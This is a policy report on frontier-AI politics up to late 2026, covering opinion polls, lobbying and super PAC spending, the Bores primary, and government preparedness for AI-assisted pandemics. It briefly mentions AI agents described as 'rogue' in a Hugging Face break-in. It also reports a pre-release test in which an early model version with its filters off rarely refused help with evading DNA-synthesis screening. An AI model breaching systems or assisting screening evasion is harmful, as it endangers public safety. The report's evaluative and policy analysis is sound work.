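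A vote against a data centre may slow AI development slightly by making computing power harder to get, though the developer can build somewhere else. It does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Electricity bills will influence the votes of people who would never write to a senator about biological weapons. A politician who sees a crowd at a meeting about AI could easily confuse concern about bills with concern about dangerous abilities.

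### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some researchers fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about different risks.

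In an experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's present harms. Every group remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Because the researchers decided which headlines each participant read, they could attribute the difference in answers to the headlines, which an ordinary opinion poll would not allow.

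The experiments suggest that readers can worry about two things at once, but they don't rule out that warnings about extinction could still take limited newspaper space and legislative time away from other problems. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from years of news coverage. The autumn polls are consistent with the experimental result, since Americans were still more worried about jobs and hacking after weeks of prominent warnings about extinction.

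### The moral-panic criticism

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that fear of AI increasingly resembles a moral panic, the sociological term for public outrage that far exceeds the actual harm and blames a simple villain. Usually, newspapers and politicians stir up fear of a marginal group. Here, Luccioni and LaCroix argue, AI companies spread the fear, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. The fear also helps them attract investment and obtain rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to pollution, surveillance and exploited workers.

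They add that "AI" is too vague a term for sensible criticism. It covers chatbots, facial recognition, scientific software and imaginary superintelligence, so people can transfer their anger about one of these to all the others. This is a good warning about the polls. A person who says AI is bad for society may be thinking of a child's homework, so the answer should not count as a judgement on frontier models. The objection is weaker against the laws covered here, because most of them apply only to models above a stated level of computing power, cost or ability.

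Their argument is most persuasive on the Hugging Face break-in. They object that describing the agents as "rogue" made OpenAI's security failure seem like a quirk of the technology, when ordinary principles of cybersecurity and corporate responsibility could have dealt with it. Senator Hawley's liability bill rests on a similar idea, although he takes the danger seriously.

The claim that companies are behind the alarm fits the evidence less well. In Sweden, academics wrote eight of the 11 opinion articles on long-term risk, and people from industry wrote only one without an academic co-author. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, are also academics. Outsiders confirmed much of Anthropic's warning about Mythos, although a company can still profit from a true warning.

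Fear of a future event is also hard to classify as a moral panic, because the usual test compares the reaction with the harm so far. By that test, any precaution against a first disaster would be excessive. Critics have to show that the forecast is wrong, and that argument is more technical than sociological. The public also hardly seems to be panicking, since AI came last of 13 issues at the height of the September warnings.

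### From coverage to opinion to policy

There is reasonable evidence from other issues that news coverage affects what people consider important. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish research in which the issues that received more coverage came to seem more important to the public over time. There is much less evidence for frontier AI. Answers to the best-known repeated questions barely changed in September, and the largest recorded fall in attitudes came before the incidents. Right-wing outlets were the ones that wrote about extinction when they covered AI safety, yet Republicans are less likely than Democrats to call extinction a high risk. The coverage sample is two years older than the poll and includes fewer than 500 articles from right-wing outlets, so this is only weak evidence that readers don't simply adopt what their newspapers emphasise.

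Politicians can also influence the public. According to research that Bruinsma and colleagues review, Swedish voters followed their parties' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s, while American legislators seem to respond more to the public. If they do, they have been slow to respond on frontier AI. By April 2025, more than two-thirds of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and most local officials had wanted regulation since 2023. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by December 2026.

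Officials knew about Mythos before the public did, so the White House did not need public alarm to respond to it. Public opinion more plausibly influenced the accord of September 29. An election was approaching, and CBS and Reuters had both published worrying polls by September 22. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, but the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results came out after the signing, so officials could have known about them only through private polling. Further disclosures of break-ins and the warnings from Coxon and Amodei came in the same weeks and could also have influenced the accord.

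In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that began the day after the accord was signed, 57% of respondents, including a third of Republicans, said the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. Such dissatisfaction does a government little electoral harm if few people vote on the issue.

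## Lobbying and election money, 2023 to 2026

By 2026 most Americans wanted stricter rules for AI, but few ranked AI among their main concerns. This gave companies, investors and advocacy groups with a direct stake in the rules more opportunity to shape them. These groups tried to raise or lower officials' interest in dangerous capabilities through testimony, private meetings, comments to agencies, paid research and staff, and election spending.

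### How organised interests reach officials

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, drew on 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, industry influence that leads to good policy does not count as capture.

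| Channel | Interviews that raised it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards certain problems, or offer their own policies as a model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or supply the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicise favourable ones |
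| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence what journalists report |

The counts do not measure how much any channel changed policy. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

Interviewees mentioned Anthropic's safety framework and the 2023 White House pledges as examples of agenda-setting. They expected such documents to influence legislation, as later happened with California's SB 53. But SB 53 also made the companies' promises enforceable, so it isn't a case of capture.

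Private access to officials is the hardest channel of influence to study. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had gone to work for Microsoft, which was then the only company with two people at Schumer's first AI forum. In May 2026, technology executives reportedly objected to President Trump's order on reviewing models shortly before he called off the signing.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for signs of influence and found 249 instances of tactics that could lead to capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating. Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and news articles would be a poor way to do so because they miss whatever reporters never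 hear about.

### Who testified in the Senate

In May 2023, Sam Altman testified at the first of six Senate hearings called "Oversight of AI", which ran into 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all 15 hours of testimony and described the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

Leach's own list of the 21 witnesses is more mixed. She lists eight only as industry representatives and three more under both industry and research, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who both wanted strong rules. Two others used to be at OpenAI, one on its board and one on its technical staff. The remaining eight were four academics, three media executives and a state official. Industry had the largest group, but not an overwhelming one. Leach lists nobody as a current representative of civil society.

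She found three dominant ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are serving the national interest by building it. She argues that industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators repeated them with fewer qualifications. Altman, for instance, hoped AI would one day help cure cancer but said current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses".

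Another of her examples is less convincing. Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of Nvidia both said the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker may well have believed it already.

Senators could believe that AI was unstoppable and still support regulation. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, since developers were in a "gold rush" with few law enforcers around, but that shortage is also a reason to hire more enforcers. He and Josh Hawley later introduced a bill to require government testing of advanced models.

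### Evidence in comments to agencies

A federal agency that proposes a rule must generally invite and consider written comments. Scholars have worried that companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the sources cited in 2,664 comments about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. They used language models to extract the sources, then compared comments of equal length. Government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

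Companies were also not unusual in citing their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

These results are good evidence against one theory of how companies influence AI rules, but weaker evidence that companies lack influence. Companies that can get private meetings have less need to cite sources in their comments. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms, so they may do the detailed work for their members. The study also leaves out more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and it cannot show whether any citation changed a rule.

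### Federal lobbying totals

Lobbyists earned almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026), citing an analysis by the reform group Issue One, reported that 11 large technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.1 million by Meta. The two totals measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

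Specialist AI developers spend much less on lobbying than Meta. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's first-quarter spending at $1.6 million and OpenAI's at $1 million. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Meta spent about twice as much in three months as Anthropic did in six. But Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's lobbying subjects.

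Companies have to disclose which issues they lobbied on, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each. A rise in a company's total lobbying spending could therefore reflect a campaign for stricter rules, a campaign against them, or a dispute about something else. For example, Anthropic's lobbying spending reached a record in the first quarter, a period that included its dispute with the Pentagon.

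The timing suggests that lobbying was more a response to political attention than a cause of it. The number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. Industry had hired 85% of these lobbyists.

### Two super PAC networks

In early 2024, only four of Wei and colleagues' interviewees considered donations an important channel of influence, although another expected them to become one. The first large AI super PAC appeared 18 months later. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

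| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2025 | Some months later, to counter Leading the Future |
| Backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million), among others |
| Aims | Light regulation, and a national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |

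*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry-backed groups as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. The groups followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024.

Each network has made some of its money hard to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The gift could still free other donors' money for campaigning. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

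### The Bores race

Using the spending reports that super PACs must file with the Federal Election Commission, Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. By these figures, Bores had almost twice as much super PAC money on his side as against him, so the spending doesn't support the simple conclusion that the AI industry bought his defeat. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Stan's two figures add up to nearly $2 million more than Sledge's total, so at least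 one of the three figures is imprecise or covers a different set of groups.

After losing, Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The race did get far more attention than an ordinary primary in a safe Democratic seat, though he also had reason to look for a consolation in his defeat.

There is little sign that Leading the Future frightened other legislators, if that was its aim. Within weeks of the primary, members of both parties were introducing bills on shutdown switches and incident reports. But the break-ins that July gave them a reason to speak up, and cautious members may have decided not to write other bills, which nobody can count.

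### The general election

Leading the Future spent much less in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future had reported $34 million in cash, so a lack of money does not explain the change.

The 5% figure was slightly too low by election day. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. That was about 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races over the whole cycle. Including other contested races would raise the share further, but most of the money still went elsewhere.

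Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with influencing key contests. However, Republicans lost control of both houses that night, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

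### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can produce an impressive record by giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, which claimed success in 86 of 93 races (92%). By her count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and ten of the 18 competitive ones (56%). Fairshake used about half of its $154.5 million to back losing candidates.

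The combined primary results for AI and cryptocurrency groups show a similar gap. In an election-night count covering 88 seats, White's *Election results* found that the groups had got the outcome they wanted in 80 (91%), but that 28% of their spending had gone to the losing side.

Even a win in a competitive race may bring a donor little influence. Bores's defeat would count as a success for Leading the Future in a tally of results, although the seat went to another supporter of AI safety. Donations to candidates in safe seats can be worthwhile even if they don't affect the result, because the winner may remember who helped. How members vote after the election would be a better measure of influence, but the Congress elected in November has not yet met.

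### Money and staff from safety advocates

Supporters of stricter rules also have wealthy donors. Politico reported in 2024 that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, had received a cryptocurrency gift worth about $665 million. That is more than eight times what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional races, though the institute can spread the money over many years and does much besides lobbying.

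Safety-minded donors also funded policy staff and researchers. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had also given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a think tank whose researchers contributed to the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

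Wei and colleagues treat outside funding of government posts as a possible way for industry to gain influence, and the same reasoning applies here. An office that gets a free expert on pandemics and runaway AI will probably hear more about those dangers than about discrimination or wages. The expert may be sincere and well qualified, but the donor has still influenced which problems the office notices. The paper discloses that Wei was a RAND fellow when he did the study.

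Most of these donors would not profit from regulation as directly as a company would from avoiding it. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic makes his case less clear, and Public First depends on people who work in the industry it wants to regulate.

This network may help explain why Biden imposed a reporting duty in 2023, before any AI disaster had occurred. Specialists who had spent years preparing for such dangers were already advising the government when ChatGPT made officials receptive. Kingdon's theory gives such people an important role, and they need funding until officials are ready to listen.

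### Whether companies' warnings are self-serving

Luccioni and LaCroix accuse AI companies of profiting from spreading fear, by using warnings both as advertising and as a way to shut out smaller rivals. David Sacks made the second accusation against Amodei.

If the warnings were mainly advertising, companies would probably keep them vague and avoid losing sales over them. Some warnings do look like advertising, such as Amodei's forecast that AI agents could soon take over the internet. But outsiders could check Anthropic's warning about Mythos, and the company gave up some sales by withholding the model. The publicity was surely worth something to Anthropic, perhaps more than the lost sales.

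The warnings seem to have backfired as advertising to the public, though investors may have reacted differently. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated public hostility to systems that might automate people's jobs "and maybe kill us all".

The accusation about rivals is easier to test. If it is right, leading developers will lobby for licences and other expensive duties, and will want small firms to face them too. Altman's suggestion of licensing in 2023 fits this, but OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 a year later and its president's support for a network that wants light regulation do not. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, yet it also observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

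The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews. One expert thought legal barriers mattered little because a training run could cost a billion dollars, and few newcomers could afford to compete anyway.

The companies deny that they want to shut anyone out. Altman told senators in 2023 that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers. Amodei answered an earlier attack from Sacks in October 2025 by saying that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. That is a reasonable answer for startups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't address those that want to replace it.

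A narrower version of the accusation is more plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because that saves them money and forces competitors to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this motive, although the law exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which looks more like an effort to protect their reputations than to keep competitors out.

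Rules can favour large companies even if everyone involved is sincere. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know little about AI turn for expertise to dominant companies, which have their own interests. The best protection is for governments to employ people who can check what companies tell them, as staff at Britain's AISI did when they tested Mythos.

### Whether demands for more evidence serve delay

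Opponents of regulation often ask for better evidence of danger first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such demands can become a way to delay action indefinitely. It compares recent statements about AI with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and the wording is uncomfortably similar.

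But similar wording doesn't prove a similar motive, since people also ask for evidence when they honestly lack it. A better test is whether the person asking supports rules that would produce the evidence. Someone who is stalling is likely to oppose even modest requirements to test models and report the results, and to ask for more proof as soon as some arrives.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should wait until they understood the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. It is sensible to ask what those added risks are, but the firm opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to record their safety tests. Its founders then funded a network that wants to override state AI laws, although disclosure laws such as SB 53 are a source of the evidence Casado wanted.

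Newsom does not fit this pattern well. He asked for empirical analysis when he vetoed SB 1047, appointed researchers to help provide it, and signed a disclosure law a year later.

The academics are harder to judge. In a 2024 article, 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had industry positions that the article did not disclose. The article was later updated with a notice that some of its writers had other affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the article also supported incident reporting, and one of the five, Fei-Fei Li, helped lead the group whose report to Newsom recommended more disclosure.

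Tran and colleagues suggest that industry's calls for evidence may be a delaying tactic, because businesses cite so little evidence in their own comments. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but sparse citation is weak evidence of an intent to delay. The paper's business category includes many firms that do not develop frontier models, and a firm may cite few sources because it is relying on its own experience.

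Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that restrict a technology from rules that help officials understand it, and argue that governments can adopt the second kind first. A ban on a model could destroy a valuable product, so it needs strong evidence of danger. A duty to report test results is much less of a burden, and without it officials may never see the strongest evidence.

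## How governments have prepared for AI that helps cause a pandemic

Since early 2024, researchers have been measuring whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology, and their results still conflict. Governments can test models, encourage checks on DNA orders and respond to outbreaks. But few of these measures are binding on AI developers or DNA suppliers, and hardly any would start automatically if a test found that a model gave such people substantial help.

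### Uplift experiments from 2024 to 2026

The first studies tested whether chatbots improved people's planning and knowledge. In January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND reported on small teams that spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable they were. Days later, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

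Planning is also only one part of the work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes stages in which a person has a harmful intention, forms an idea, turns it into biological data such as a genome, makes a living organism from that data, and then grows and tests the organism. Help with one stage may achieve little if the person gets stuck at another.

Later models gave much more help with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With access to models from 2025, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted, but this comparison favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes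 per question. Just ten of the 57 novices answered the questions in six of the eight sets. The overall effect is still large, and the models often did even better on their own.

The largest public laboratory trial had a different result. In summer 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Four people with AI completed the central tasks, compared with five without it.

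The group with AI got further on most of the individual steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for those models and users, but a worrying one is still possible. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though neither funder had authority over the design.

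### Why the question is still disputed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reanalysed the trial's records for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had often given bad advice. Many people had instead taken the trial as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. That view had some support, since both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

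The original analysis of one task counted 56 participants with AI as having chosen the right materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues checked their notebooks and found that only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. The 2026 models they tested no longer made several of the mistakes. This is good evidence that the 2025 trial understates what current models can do, but better advice on paper may not produce the same improvement in a laboratory. Repeating the trial with newer models would be a much better test.

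Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that governments should not rely on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest routes need only basic laboratory skills. Hong's trial offers some support for this, since novices did much better than expected at growing cells, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. But they did much worse than expected at the later tasks, which supports the view that inexperience is a barrier.

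Tests of the newest models do not settle the matter either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier models. This finding is more credible because SecureBio contributed to most of the research that suggests greater danger. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a small test by a company called Gamow Labs, the best AI agents met only about 41% of the criteria for choosing the next experiment in a real research project, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also begun to examine how much of a simulated laboratory procedure a model can carry out alone. If agents become good at that, a novice's lack of skill will matter less.

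Actual misuse so far has looked quite different from these experiments. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), at least two involved researchers who wanted help making dangerous viruses more harmful, and the users had hidden which countries they were in. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases were evidence not of an imminent threat but of research linked to "state actors of concern". Trials with novices do not measure how much AI helps skilled government scientists.

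### If-then plans

Under an if-then plan, a government would agree in advance to take a specific action if a specific finding were made, much like the if-then commitments in company safety frameworks. In 2025, the US National Academies recommended a version in which officials would watch for a particular dangerous ability once someone had collected the data needed to train a model in it. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop where experts strongly supported plans with concrete triggers and responses agreed beforehand.

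In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) recalls an example from ordinary disease control. In 2023, a bird flu virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi advised him to wait, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. They checked records from nearby emergency rooms and found no unusual rise. The agreed trigger prevented a false alarm, and it would also have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

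On December 8, 2026, RAND published *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a framework for specialised models that work on biological data, such as those that design proteins. It matches particular hazardous abilities with policy responses, including steps governments can take before a tool has the ability. Lee (2026) and five RAND colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules cannot respond to a new ability in anything close to real time.

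Panjabi's own list covers the step from a computer to a laboratory, and he pairs each of three warning signs with an action:

- if a person without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert, independent evaluators should be testing models before release;
- if someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory, officials should be able to trace the design to the tool that produced it;
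- if AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, governments should expand screening at DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of desktop DNA machines.

His first two actions are more ways of detecting the sign than responses to it, so a government would need them in place beforehand. The third pair of sign and action is closer to an if-then plan, but officials would still have a lot to decide between the finding and the response.

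Suppose officials plan to act if a model doubles novices' success in a laboratory trial. They must also decide how much proof to require. If they waited for a statistically significant result, a trial like the one in 2025 would miss a real doubling of the odds about 64% of the time. If they acted whenever a trial could not rule out a doubling, the 2025 result would already have triggered the plan, because its range of plausible effects extended to a 2.62-fold increase. The first rule favours developers and the second favours caution, and officials will find it much harder to choose fairly between them once they know which company's model is involved.

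The time a laboratory trial takes would also be a problem. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time the developers had newer models. Officials would probably need a quick provisional trigger based on tests like SecureBio's, which a laboratory trial could then confirm or cancel.

The last step would be screening. American officials could ask every supplier to screen, but only Congress could make it compulsory for the whole industry, and Panjabi notes that a bipartisan Senate bill has not moved since January 2026. Officials would therefore have the finding before anyone had the power to act on it. Mengesha and colleagues argue more generally that governments should assign responsibility and legal powers long before any model reaches a threshold. Congress could solve this by passing the law now and having its strictest parts take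 effect only when the trigger is met.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, sets out a broader plan that covers prevention, early detection, tracing an attack to its source, medical response and recovery. Its premise is that an attacker has less to gain against a country that can spot and contain an outbreak quickly. A separate RAND report in August, which recommends nine measures, also treats public health as a form of deterrence, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). This approach also works against natural outbreaks, so the money is not wasted if AI never becomes dangerous in this way. It will not deter someone who does not care whether the attack succeeds, and it does not give officials a point at which to restrict a model. The Belfer plan and the if-then plans are more useful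 together than either is alone.

### What governments have in place

Screening DNA orders is the most practical barrier outside the AI companies. Suppliers compare the sequence a customer wants with those of known dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is. The industry began screening voluntarily. In 2024, President Biden's administration drew up rules for scientists with federal funding, and in May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. In August 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) still recommended ways to establish enforceable requirements.

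The delay is surprising because Hopkins finds that both parties and much of the industry support mandatory screening. Reputable suppliers have a commercial reason to want it, since they already pay for checks that careless competitors can skip. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins thinks American requirements could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to meet them to sell in the United States.

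Compulsory screening would still have a technical weakness. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that comparing orders with a list will probably miss some AI-designed agents, because they may not resemble anything on it. CSIS wants screening tools to use AI, and CAISI to test specialised biological models as well as chatbots.

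Testing before release can lead developers to change a model, even when the testing is voluntary. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its launch. It found that an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused to help with evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The version with full safeguards had refused throughout, but the model's own refusals matter if someone gets past the filters. CAISI and AISI do similar work, also by agreement with the companies. The White House's June order on reviewing models covers only hacking, so it does not address biological risks.

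Emergency powers are stronger but poorly suited to the problem. The Defense Production Act lets a president require manufacturers to fill government orders first, which helps in producing vaccines. It also lets a president demand information from companies, as Biden did with AI developers. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Act does not clearly allow a president to forbid a company from releasing a product, and a court would probably scrutinize any attempt to use it that way. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and in June 2026 they made two Anthropic models unavailable to the public.

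Plans for responding to outbreaks are older and better tested, though they can fail if governments prepare for the wrong disease. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic flu was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Their pilot study found that existing institutions could handle more of a biological crisis than of a loss of control over AI. This result is tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities and did most of the rating themselves.

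| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders in the United States | Voluntary for the industry as a whole; a binding law is only proposed | Lists may miss AI-designed sequences |
| Tests by CAISI and AISI | Voluntary | A company can refuse |
| The EU AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks | Binding | Mostly covers models on the European market |
| China's registration of public AI services | Binding | Leaves out models used only inside a company |
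| Official testing of specialised biological models | Proposed | Academics publish many of these tools freely |
| Defense Production Act | Binding when a president uses it | No clear power to stop a release |
| Export controls | Binding when the Commerce Department uses them | Written for foreign access, not public safety |
| International Health Regulations, which require states to report serious outbreaks | Binding on states that are party to them | Apply only after people fall ill |
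| If-then plans for governments | Proposed | Depend on powers that may not exist |

### Scenario: an unreleased model greatly helps novices

Suppose a test in 2027 finds that an American company's unreleased model triples novices' success in a laboratory trial. The answers below are inferences from each government's legal powers and past conduct.

A deregulating US administration might not hear about the result, because no federal law requires a company to report it. California's SB 53 requires prompt reports of safety incidents, but a bad test result alone doesn't count as one. If the company did tell CAISI, officials could lawfully ask it to hold the model back, demand more information under the Defense Production Act, or impose export controls.

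Judging by its record, the Trump administration would probably start with a private request to the company. In June 2026 it persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch, and it used export controls when it was worried about an Anthropic model. Both cases involved models with strong hacking abilities, which agencies wanted to use themselves. The administration did very little after Anthropic and OpenAI applied their stronger biology safeguards in 2025. But those companies had said only that they could not rule the danger out, and a tripling would be much harder to ignore. The most likely outcome in the first month is a quiet delay that the company describes as its own decision. Export controls would become likely if the company refused. A new rule for all developers would be unlikely.

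**An administration inclined to regulate** would start with nearly the same laws. It would probably be more open about the finding and use the Defense Production Act to demand test results from every leading developer, as Biden's did. A permanent rule would take much longer, since Biden's officials had not finished theirs when he left office. The administration could ask Congress for the power to delay releases, but a month is too short to pass an ordinary bill. The outcome for the model might therefore be the same under either president. The larger difference would come afterwards, when this administration would try to write a general rule in response to the episode, while the other would probably treat it as a single case.

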